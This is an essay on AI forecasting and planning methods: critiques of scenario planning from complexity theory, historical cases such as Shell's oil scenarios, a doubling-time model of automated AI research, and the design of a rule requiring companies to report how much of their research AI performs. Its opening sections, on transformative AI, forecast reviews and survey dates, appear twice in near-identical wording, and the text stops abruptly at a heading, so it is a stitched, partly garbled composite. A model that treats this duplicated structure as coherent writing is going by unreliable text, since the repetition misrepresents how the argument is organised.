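# Planning for AI futures too complex for scenarios: what scenario exercises assume and what backcasting, wargames, red teams and small policy experiments add

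## Deciding about AI without a usable forecast

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the idea roughly this form in 2016, and forecasters have since tried to tie it to something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. AI has not yet caused a change of that size, but people in governments, AI companies and research institutes already have to decide which safety rules to write, which specialists to hire, and how much money to set aside for workers whose jobs may disappear. These choices depend on when transformative AI comes and what it looks like. Planners prepare mostly by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of how the future could go. Other tools include wargames, small policy trials, and backcasting, which starts from a desired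 future and works backwards.

These preparations would matter less if somebody could supply a reliable date. So far nobody can.

### What the forecasts offer

RAND, a non-profit US research organisation with long experience of defence planning, published a good recent review of AI forecasting in April 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models that project the growth of computing power, and simple extrapolation of trends. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI is defined by ability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, which could come years later. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The review adds no new data,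 so it is more useful as an overview of the field than as a source for any single number.

Sarma and colleagues' main complaint is that AGI forecasters have no track record to check. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. AGI would arrive only once and had not arrived when they wrote, so no such record exists. They cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or of predictions that had already failed. Forecasters do have records on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will reach a given test score by a given year, but nobody knows how far that skill carries over to AGI. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, gives a reason to doubt that it does.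 Good forecasters start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and the arrival of transformative AI has no obvious set of similar events.

Forecasts also vary with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" it was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the gap to a real difference, since automating labour takes deployment as well as ability, but they also list it among the effects of question framing. They report that a change of framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

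The forecast dates also change. A similar survey one year before that one had given a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans by 2060, and of full automation of labour by 2164. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. Individual forecasters revise in both directions, but the general drift across methods is towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues regard that drift as a real signal because it shows up in several independent methods. I would discount this somewhat, since they also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives and can make the same mistakes.

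## Deciding about AI without a usable forecast

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it roughly this way in 2016, and forecasters have since tried to define it by something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. It has not happened yet, but people in governments, AI companies and research institutes already have to decide which safety rules to write, which specialists to hire, and how much money to set aside for workers whose jobs may disappear. These choices depend on when transformative AI comes and what it looks like. People prepare mostly by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of how the future could go. They can also use wargames, small policy trials, and backcasting, which starts from a desired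 future and works backwards.

These preparations would matter less if somebody could supply a reliable date. So far nobody can.

### What the forecasts offer

In April 2026 RAND, a non-profit US research organisation with long experience of defence planning, published a good review of AI forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models that project the growth of computing power, and extrapolation of trends. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI is defined by ability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, which could come years later. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it. The review adds no new data, so it is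 more useful as an overview of the field than as a source for any single number.

Their main complaint is that forecasters have no track record on the arrival of AGI. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or of predictions that had already failed. Forecasters do have records on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will reach a given test score by a given year, but nobody knows how far that skill carries over. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, gives a reason to doubt that it does. Good forecasters start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and the arrival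 of transformative AI has no obvious set of similar events.

The wording of survey questions makes AI forecasts even less reliable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the "full automation of labor" the median was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a real difference, since automating labour takes deployment as well as ability, but they also list it among the effects of question framing. They report that a change of framing can move the answer by ten to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

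The dates also change over time. A similar survey one year earlier had put the same two milestones at 2060 and 2164. On Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, the median date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. Individual forecasters revise in both directions, but the general drift is towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues regard the drift as a real signal because it appears in several independent methods. But they also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives and can make the same mistakes together, so the methods may be less independent than they seem.

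Waiting for experts to agree is a poor plan, because they may well keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or plainly fails to. Some preparations also take years. Sarma and colleagues give the example of retraining schemes and stronger unemployment insurance, which need long legislative and administrative work before laid-off workers can use them. Defence planners already prepare for wars while disagreeing about how likely those wars are.

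There is a serious case against regulating AI early, because premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never tried. Sarma and colleagues answer that governments should prioritise measures that help whatever happens, such as building technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. That advice covers the easy cases but gives much less guidance on measures that burden somebody, as most regulation does.

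### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2047. A scenario is a detailed story of one way the future could go. People use scenarios to prepare, and a scenario need not be likely. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, has set out three: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. A finance ministry could test a pension reform against all three to see where it fails, without deciding which one it believes.

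Scenarios and forecasts work together. Convergence Analysis argues that scenarios help planners find the questions worth forecasting, because when a policy works in some futures and fails in others, planners need to know which futures are more likely. A forecast alone can leave an official unsure what to do. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

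Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the list of possible outcomes. All three disagreements exist for AI. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, but the two groups' estimates did not converge. Researchers also disagree about what would lead to AGI, with some expecting today's methods to get there with more computing power and data and others thinking new methods are needed. The possible outcomes are disputed too. Some researchers doubt that "AGI arrives" describes an event at all, since AI abilities grow unevenly and a system can be expert at one task and poor at the next.

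The difference between complicated and complex systems matters for choosing a method. A complicated system has many parts, but experts can work out its behaviour in advance. A mechanic who knows a car engine, for instance, can predict what a worn part will do. A complex system has parts that react to each other, so people can explain its patterns afterwards but cannot work them out beforehand. In a market, for example, traders watch other traders, a fall in prices makes some of them sell, and the sales push prices down further. After a crash there are many good explanations, but hardly any were available the week before. AI development is much like a market, since companies respond to rivals, investors and regulators. Critics from complexity theory argue that scenario writers too often plan for it as though it were merely complicated.

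### Five ways to prepare

The methods differ in who sits in the room and in what they carry out of it.

- In a scenario exercise, analysts, officials or outside experts pick the features of the future they are least sure of and build a few contrasting stories from them. They end up with a set of futures in which they can try out a policy.
- Backcasting brings together people with a stake in an issue, who describe a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They end up with a path, including something to do first.
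- In a wargame, people play rival actors, such as two governments and an AI company, and each move changes what the others face; in a tabletop exercise, the simpler form, they talk an unfolding situation through. The organisers end up with a record of what the players chose and why.
- For a red-team simulation, the organisers tell a team, or a machine, to defeat a plan, rule or safeguard. They end up with a list of ways in which it fails.
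- In a safe-to-fail policy experiment, a public body and a few participants try a measure for real, on a scale small and reversible enough that failure does little harm. They end up with evidence of how people reacted.

### The reporting question

These methods are easier to compare on a single policy problem, such as AI companies' growing use of their own systems for AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building the next systems. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better AI can do more of this work, which can in turn produce better AI. AISI warns that the speed-up could outpace people's ability to measure what new systems can do and to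 test safeguards for them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop broadly agreed that companies were already speeding up their research this way but disagreed sharply about how far it would go.

Sarma and colleagues propose that planners decide in advance which observable signs should make them reconsider. One is the share of AI research that AI systems have substantially automated. If that share passes 50 percent, they write, the assumptions behind the slower scenarios need revising.

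Outsiders cannot see that share, however, because the informative records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the companies. The public may not notice the consequences either. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares the public to a bystander who watches one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and sees two very fast cars. This raises the question of whether AI companies should have to report when AI does most of their AI research, and what should happen then.

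Lawmakers have come close to asking AI developers how much of their research AI does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in June 2026, would give developers of designated models seven days to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce. One is evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially accelerate or automate AI research in ways the developer believes could seriously affect national security or public safety. Fines could reach $2 million per violation, with each day counting separately. This reporting requirement depends on what a model can do, not on how much of a company's research AI actually does.

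The first difficulty is measuring that second quantity. The AI company Anthropic has published several figures about itself, and they point to different answers. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the company said in May that its model Claude had written 80 percent of its merged code, the code that engineers accept into the shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that as of August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work with only high-level supervision. The company is therefore far over a 50 percent line by share of merged code, but only just over halfway to it by share of R&D work.

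Research involves more than writing code. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide it into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and they observe that existing tests of AI mostly cover software engineering. They propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its R&D spending between labour and capital such as computing power. They say that no single metric is enough.

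Asking staff can also mislead. In a 2025 trial by METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the result is a reason for caution about any rule that relies on what people say about their own work. Secrecy limits outside checking. METR estimated this November, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance accounts for 80 percent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Salvaggio reports that the company redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors.

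A threshold that looks cautious when officials start drafting it could also be outdated by the time they finish. GovAI's figure rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months, and the House bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days just to decide which models and developers it covers.

Companies would also react to the rule. If passing 50 percent brings inspections, a company has reason to keep a person nominally in charge of enough tasks to stay below that. It also has reason to count generously if a high share impresses investors, and Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to go public when the METR estimate appeared. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law on this point, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

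Deciding what should then follow is, if anything, harder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has established which value of these metrics means too much risk, and that Anthropic, which publishes some of them, has set no threshold at which they would trigger limits. A high share is not necessarily bad. Chan and colleagues explain that automation could weaken oversight, because people lose touch with the code and have more of it to review, or strengthen it, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help with the checking. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires because AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without dramatic changes in policy. They want triggers for reassessment without a promise of any particular response. The House bill is similarly open-ended. Governments could not use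 a report to regulate the company that filed it, but they could use it to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and the text does not define the boundary between the two.

A good answer to the reporting question would therefore have to contain the following:

- a definition of what companies count, tight enough that two companies doing the same work would report about the same number, and somebody outside the company who can check it;
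- the level, or the rate of change, at which a report falls due, with a reason for putting it there;
- who receives the report (Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals), and what that person has to decide, by when;
- an account of how companies would probably respond, including the cheapest way to stay under the line;
- how the rule would do if automation races ahead and how it would do if it stalls, including what it would have cost for nothing in the second case;
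- a date for looking at the rule again, and the evidence that would lead its makers to tighten it or drop it.

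## Do scenario exercises assume a stable, knowable world?

A good reporting rule has to work whether AI takes over AI research quickly or the process stalls. Anyone who checks a draft rule against both possibilities is already running a small scenario exercise. Critics who draw on complexity theory think this is the wrong tool for AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. The people running a scenario exercise pick a few driving variables and reason out the effects beforehand.
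2. This works where experts can trace causes and where disturbances die out.
3. AI development feeds on itself, reacts to predictions, and throws up variables that nobody listed.
4. A scenario exercise therefore gives a false picture of AI development, and planners who rely on it will prepare for the wrong things.

The argument combines stability and knowability into one condition, but one can exist without the other. For example, a doctor may know exactly why a patient is about to collapse. It is harder to say whether planners can have that sort of knowledge about AI.

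### Snowden's and Michel's versions

Dave Snowden, a management theorist, created the Cynefin framework, which sorts situations by how easily people can connect causes to effects. He recommends expert analysis for complicated situations. For complex ones, he recommends acting on a small scale and watching what happens. In an undated essay for his company, Cognitive Edge, he calls scenario planning "a complicated technique not a complex one".

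Snowden's objection is mostly about how groups behave. A workshop can settle too early on a few outcomes, especially if a powerful participant likes them. Once an organisation commits to its scenarios, people tend to overlook events that fit none of them, and factions use the scenarios to promote their own projects. He also points out that the method began with armies, which plan a single campaign or battle against an intelligent opponent, while a company or ministry has to consider a much wider environment over a longer period. If the uncertainty in that environment is real, he thinks trying to map it all away increases the organisation's risk.

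Snowden calls scenarios "a useful but bounded technique" and says that national scenarios in Singapore and elsewhere have informed policy. He would even use them within his own method, in which large numbers of people contribute short accounts of what they see and interpret them. Software maps the results as a landscape, with hollows for stable patterns and rough ground where things could change quickly. Planners can then write scenarios about a small hollow that might deepen. So he objects mainly to small groups that write a few futures once and then stop looking. He reports that scenarios rarely change operational decisions, but he admits that his evidence is anecdotal, and his own company sells the software he recommends.

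In *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (IMD, 2023), management professor Stefan Michel lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearables, and concludes that a strategist would have to follow 16,777,239 combinations of them. He thinks scenario planning works best with one critical uncertainty, such as the oil price. He doubts that anyone can write coherent, plausible and likely scenarios when so many variables affect each other.

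Michel got the number from ChatGPT, and it is wrong. Twenty-four technologies form 276 pairs. They form 2<sup>24</sup> possible sets of any size, and subtracting the 24 single technologies and the empty set leaves 16,777,191 combinations of two or more. Adding the 24 instead of subtracting it gives ChatGPT's figure.

The error is small, but even the correct number would be weak evidence of complexity, because a machine with 24 parts has just as many combinations and can still be complicated rather than complex. A few strong links between the parts matter more than many weak ones, and many of the links on Michel's list are probably weak. Blockchain and wearable technology, for instance, have no obvious bearing on how much AI research is done by AI.

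Michel also argues that exponential progress makes forecasts impossible. But a quantity that doubles every year is easy to forecast until its doubling time changes.

### Near and far from equilibrium

The idea that disturbances die out comes from physics. Loosely speaking, a system near equilibrium returns to roughly where it was after a push. When a cook gently heats a thin layer of oil in a pan, heat passes up through the oil and any small swirl fades. Once the bottom is hot enough compared with the top, a small swirl grows instead, and the whole layer forms rolling cells. A physicist can predict that the cells will form, but not which way a particular cell will turn, because that depends on chance. The chemist Ilya Prigogine won the 1977 Nobel Prize largely for his theory of patterns like these, which last only while energy keeps flowing through the system.

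The economist W. Brian Arthur made a similar point about markets. He studied products that become more attractive as more people use them. His best-known example is the contest between VHS and Betamax video recorders. As more households bought VHS machines, shops stocked more VHS films, which gave other households a reason to buy VHS too. A market like this has several possible end states, and small early events can decide which it reaches. In textbook models, by contrast, a growing firm eventually meets rising costs, which pull the market back towards a single balance.

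Arthur's theory gives the critics only limited support. An analyst who can name the possible end states but cannot predict which one will occur has a good reason to write a scenario for each. Scenarios fail when the market reaches an end state that nobody has thought of.

To show that AI development is unstable, a critic has to show that small disturbances grow. The enormous flow of money and electricity into AI doesn't show this, because a system can be stable while far from physical equilibrium, the state in which nothing flows and no work can happen. *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (Emery and Trist, 1965) explains that living things stay stable because they keep taking in energy from outside. A human body, for example, is far from physical equilibrium for its whole life and still recovers from most colds.

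### How a small error changes the kind of future

In AI research, small disturbances might well grow, because better AI speeds up the work that produces better AI. Suppose the first doubling of AI research output takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. *k* is above 1 if the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs AI's help, and below 1 if the reverse is true. Unless *k* is exactly 1, the total time for *n* doublings is 12 × (1 − *k*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *k*) months.

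| *k* | First two doublings | The twentieth doubling alone | All twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22.8 months | about 7 weeks | 8.8 years |
| 1 | 24 months | 12 months | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 25.2 months | 6.1 years | 57.3 years |

Suppose the first doubling of research output takes a year and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. Twenty doublings, which multiply output about a million times, take about 57 years if *k* is 1.1 and under nine years if it is 0.9. But after two doublings the cases are only 2.4 months apart, and nobody can measure research output precisely enough to distinguish them. Even estimates of AI's share of the work at Anthropic depend heavily on what people count.

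The two cases differ more in how growth behaves than in the date. When *k* is 1.1, growth keeps slowing. When it is 0.9, each doubling comes so much sooner than the last that infinitely many would fit into ten years. That is impossible, so something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips or the time experiments take, would have to slow growth first. A small initial difference also shrinks in the first case and grows in the second. If one company starts six months ahead of another and neither copies the other, the leader's output is about 40 percent higher at the start in either case. Eight years later, the lead has shrunk to about 22 percent if *k* is 1.1, but the leader produces nearly seven times as much if *k* is 0.9.

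Researchers disagree about which of these worlds we live in, though they seldom put it in terms of *k*. Sarma and colleagues describe people who expect a rapid takeoff, in which automated research makes years of progress in months or weeks inside the laboratories. That would need a *k* well below 1. With a *k* of 0.5, for example, every doubling after the first would fit into one more year. Those who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage, which fits a *k* only a little below 1. Others expect lasting bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas, so that a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds people. In effect, they expect a *k* above 1.

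Something similar has already happened with real data. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, with signs of a recent speed-up. Sarma and colleagues calculated that agents would handle week-long projects by the late 2020s if the steady trend continued, but as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the speed-up lasted. This shows how much a forecast can depend on whether a doubling time is constant, although task length does not measure research output. METR's more recent estimate, that AI assistance explains most of an acceleration at Anthropic, suggests that *k* is below 1 for now, though a bottleneck could raise it later.

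So officials could learn little about *k* from a report that a high share of research is automated. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace. A company could pass the 50 percent threshold in either kind of future, so a useful report would also have to cover how fast the research is moving.

### Predictions that change the outcome

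Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can change what they predict, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues describe it working in both directions. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation look urgent, so they may speed up AI development. Pessimistic forecasts may slow it down by discouraging investment or making people complacent.

Their main example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace, and the industry came to treat his observation as a timetable. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since companies knew they would fall behind if they failed to keep pace. The US Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments plan together. Reflexivity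 made the future easier to predict in this case, so it does not automatically support the critics.

Acting on a prediction can also stop it from coming true. Suppose a government reads a scenario about runaway automation and passes a strict reporting law that slows AI companies down. The scenario then fails to come true because the government took it seriously, and anyone who scores it later will probably mark it as wrong.

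Scenario writers can include the reactions of rivals and regulators, but reactions to the scenario itself are much harder to include. If officials publish a scenario in which 50 percent automation is the danger point, companies may try to stay under it, as they would with a legal threshold. The critics are therefore right that predictions about AI affect what happens, but this does the most damage to planners who publish a precise threshold and assume its meaning won't change.

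### What stays regular

Some parts of AI development are steady enough to plan around. The computing power used to train leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates for AGI as highly robust signals. They rate the continued improvement of models with more computing power and data as medium in robustness, and specific dates and forecasts of economic impact as low.

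These ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, and a signal can be both without predicting when AGI will arrive. Investment is also partly reflexive, since the companies that spend the most tend to make the boldest claims about AI, and some may be spending for fear that a rival will get there first. Still, the ratings show that AI is not wholly unknowable. Planners know a fair amount about what goes into AI, though much less about what will come out.

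Scenario planners also have to cope with events that nobody listed as driving variables. In January 2026 Moltbook, a social network with more than a million AI agents on it, drew public attention, and security researchers then found that people were directing much of the activity. Few planners would have chosen this as a driving variable the year before. Even regular reviews go out of date quickly. The International AI Safety Report, an annual review by a large group of experts, came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of the year.

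### Did scenario planners expect stability?

Some of the ideas behind today's scenario practice come from writing about instability. Emery and Trist describe a British food company that held about 65 percent of the market for a canned vegetable. It spent several million pounds on an automated factory that could make only that product efficiently. During construction, the government lifted the last post-war controls on steel strip and tin, so small firms that packed imported fruit and needed winter work could buy cheap cans. Meanwhile, the spread of frozen food had left farmers abroad with cheap vegetables that were unsuitable for freezing, and the new supermarkets wanted goods to sell under their own names. The small firms canned these vegetables for the supermarkets, and within three years they had more than half the market. The company's managers had failed to notice that these separate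 outside events were connecting.

Emery and Trist called the most extreme settings of this kind "turbulent fields", where the consequences of an action may be "amplified beyond all expectation". They attributed this partly to companies' growing reliance on research and development to keep up with competitors, which describes AI companies fairly well. Emery (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, presented the scheme as a further development of open-systems thinking and named Prigogine as one of its sources, so the critics and their opponents draw partly on the same physics.

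However, Emery and Trist never mention scenarios. They looked to shared values and cooperation between different kinds of organisation, and worried that new values might spread too slowly. Scenario scholars adopted the theory later. In *Strategic Planning in Turbulent Environments*, Ramírez and Selsky (2016) contrast it with conventional strategy based on neoclassical economics. The publisher's description of *Strategic Reframing* (2016), a guide to the scenario method taught at Oxford, begins with the criticism that "Traditional strategy assumes stability and predictability". These sources show what scenario scholars now intend, but not whether the people who run workshops for a ministry or a company follow them.

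Better evidence comes from Shell, which developed scenario planning for its own use in the early 1970s. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985), one of the planners in charge at the time, calls uncertainty "a basic structural feature" of the business environment. He says that forecasts fail when companies most need them, because they usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today. He also has an answer to Michel. He considered scenarios that merely put the oil price at $20 or $40 a barrel a crude first generation, of little help to anyone making a decision.

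Wack's team of planners at Shell made progress when they studied the oil-producing countries one by one. They compared each country's reserves with its capacity to spend the revenue usefully, and found that no country had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia, for example, could pump far more oil than it needed to fund its useful spending. The planners concluded that when prices rose, the main exporters would have an interest in selling less oil, at least for some years. In a stable market, a higher price brings out more supply, which pulls the price back down. The planners expected the opposite, so they were not assuming that disturbances die out.

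They even used scenarios to challenge that assumption. In one of their 1972 scenarios, oil kept flowing as managers expected. The planners nicknamed it the "three-miracles" scenario because it required three unlikely things. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil region at once, producing countries would have to drain their fields to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Many managers had been planning on something close to this without noticing what it depended on.

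The Shell planners did assume they could know a good deal about the future. Wack looked for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened but whose effects have not yet appeared. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges means a flood downstream a few days later. By 1973 his team treated a major disruption in oil supply as certain, but its date, its size and the reactions to it as uncertain. In their 1972 scenarios they had placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

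Oil was in some ways an easy case, because a small number of governments controlled the supply and outsiders could estimate reserves and national budgets. The equivalent facts about AI research are in the companies' private records. The Shell story also comes from Wack, who had an interest in its success, but he is frank about the limits. He writes that after the 1972 scenarios, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them, which fits what Snowden says about scenarios and operational decisions. Shell also warned the governments of oil-importing countries, and the planners concluded that those governments would react only after the event.

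The charge fits some later practitioners much better than it fits Wack. McKinsey's guide *The use and abuse of scenarios*, written after the 2008 financial crisis, lists economic reaction among the things planners can count on. Rising demand lifts prices, higher prices bring more supply, and "Nothing increases in price forever, in real terms." The guide treats economies as fundamentally cyclical. It tells strategists to be very cautious about claims of a new paradigm, and to test them by extending the trend for at least 25 years and asking how long it can really last.

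This is sensible advice for house prices, but it could badly mislead someone planning for AI. Computing power that grows fourfold a year would increase about a million billion times in 25 years, so that trend will certainly break. The test doesn't show when it will break, and AI could change a great deal before then. The guide acknowledges that timing remains a problem. It also warns against using a single variable, and advises against scenarios altogether when uncertainty is too great to build them reliably.

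### Plausible and probable

Scenario planners also reply that they are not trying to describe the future. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, writing in Harvard Business Review (2013), say that planning in the Shell style "has never really been about predicting the future". Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world. If a scenario is only meant to make people think, the complaint that it misdescribes AI is much weaker.

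The reply depends on participants thinking differently when nobody asks them for probabilities. The most common method asks them for outcomes that are extreme but still plausible. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word "plausible" has the intended effect. They ran a simulated exercise during the coronavirus pandemic, in which one group considered further waves of the virus in Britain and another the British housing market. The researchers asked participants for extreme values of outcomes such as the number of deaths, and specified that the values should still be probable for some participants, still plausible for others, and surprising for others.

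People who heard "plausible" gave much the same values as people who heard "probable", and a follow-up showed that people understood the two words similarly. "Surprising" produced more extreme values than either. Participants who saw a more complex web of causes did not widen their estimates, which counts against the idea that a richer diagram prepares people for complexity. This was one step of a simulated exercise, not a full workshop with senior officials, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. But the results suggest that participants can go on making predictions even when the planners officially make none.

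In an anecdote from McKinsey, consultants presented a scenario with oil at $70 a barrel when the price was $120. When somebody asked what would happen at $10, the consultants called the idea unnecessarily radical. The price soon fell below $50. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists*, on the use of fictional scenarios about AI in security policy, similarly argues that moving from probabilities to possibilities avoids some errors in judgement but leaves room for many other biases.

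### Which exercises the charge hits

The charge is strongest against an exercise that is run once, with two variables on a grid, and then treated as a complete list of futures. *How plausibility-based scenario practices are grappling with complexity* (Wilkinson, Kupers and Mangalagiu, 2013) defends scenarios as a way into complexity thinking, but says that complexity science challenges scenarios that people build only once, especially when they deduce the stories from a framework chosen at the start. The grid can be less rigid in practice. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramírez and Wilkinson, 2014) found that even planners from the same school interpret it in very different ways.

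The charge also applies to exercises in which planners expect trends to reverse on their own or build their plan around the most likely scenario. McKinsey recommends planning around the most likely scenario, with contingency plans for the others. An organisation that does this is relying on a forecast again, and for AI it would have to choose the most likely future using the kind of estimates that Sarma and colleagues rate as least robust.

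This criticism largely doesn't apply to an exercise that builds instability into its scenarios. For the reporting question, planners could write one future in which *k* is below 1 and another in which it is above 1, without choosing between them. Suppose the law requires a report once a year. In the ninth year, with *k* at 1.1, research output grows by about half between one report and the next. With *k* at 0.9, it grows nearly a hundredfold, and an annual report would be close to useless. Officials could handle both futures by requiring reports more often when progress speeds up, perhaps each time some agreed measure doubles. They can see that a fixed yearly date is a weakness without knowing *k*, but they need a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate.

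Planners can also revise the scenarios as evidence comes in, and ask participants for surprising outcomes as well as plausible ones. The critics are right that neither practice will produce a complete list of variables. Nobody can work out from a scenario all the ways companies would respond to a reporting rule, for example. Officials could spend a day imagining how two AI companies might count a task that an engineer and an AI system did together, but they would probably learn more by asking two companies to fill in a trial report.

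## How scenario exercises are built and used to test policies

Before officials can test a reporting rule against possible futures, scenario builders have to decide which futures to include. They do this in small steps, such as choosing a variable, ruling out a combination of values or cutting a long list of scenarios down to five. Any of these steps can determine the test's result in advance.

### From two variables to nine

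In the most common method, a group lists the factors that could shape an issue, picks the two that look most important and uncertain, and gives each two extreme values. The group then writes a story for each of the four combinations. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) notes that workshops consider only as many factors as they have time for and usually produce three to five stories.

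For the reporting question, a group might choose the speed of automated research and the number of companies leading it as its two axes. If research is fast and one company leads, the regulator has only one firm to watch but must react within weeks. If research is slow and many companies lead, the regulator has plenty of time but many companies' reports to review. Comparing these scenarios would be useful, but the group would not test the rule against companies that cheat, because neither axis covers honesty.

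*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), introduces five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. It sorts them by whether automated research brings rapid progress and by whether one actor or several control development. These two variables, with two values each, give only four combinations, but the scenarios came from a larger grid.

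CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent. The analysts dropped job losses, for example, because these depend largely on what AI systems can do. They turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For automated AI R&D, the answer is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them that way. This test is stricter than the 50 percent threshold for reporting, because research would go only twice as fast if AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed.

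Nine yes-or-no questions make 512 combinations. The analysts removed those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and the four exclusions they describe would alone leave 210. One exclusion rules out a strategic race between the US and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI would probably not become a national security priority unless AI research was automated. That is debatable, since governments may race towards a capability before anyone has it.

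The analysts also left out futures in which anyone can download and run powerful open-weight models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They did so because they considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, not because they thought such futures unlikely. An official who tests a ban on open-weight models against this set will therefore judge the ban too favourably.

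The analysts then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, to avoid overwhelming readers. They drafted each story year by year and sent the drafts to 20 outside experts, none directly employed by AI companies. The analysts had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some reviewers expected a long standoff, so the Arms Race scenario now has both endings. CFG does not say how likely any scenario is.

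The analysts added the numbers last, choosing growth rates to match each story. The computing power for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. The resulting graphs help readers compare the scenarios but are not independent evidence for them. The analysts published their reasoning, so readers can check it and notice, for example, that a "narrow" American lead over China means less than a year in one place and at least a year in another.

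### A shared set for government departments

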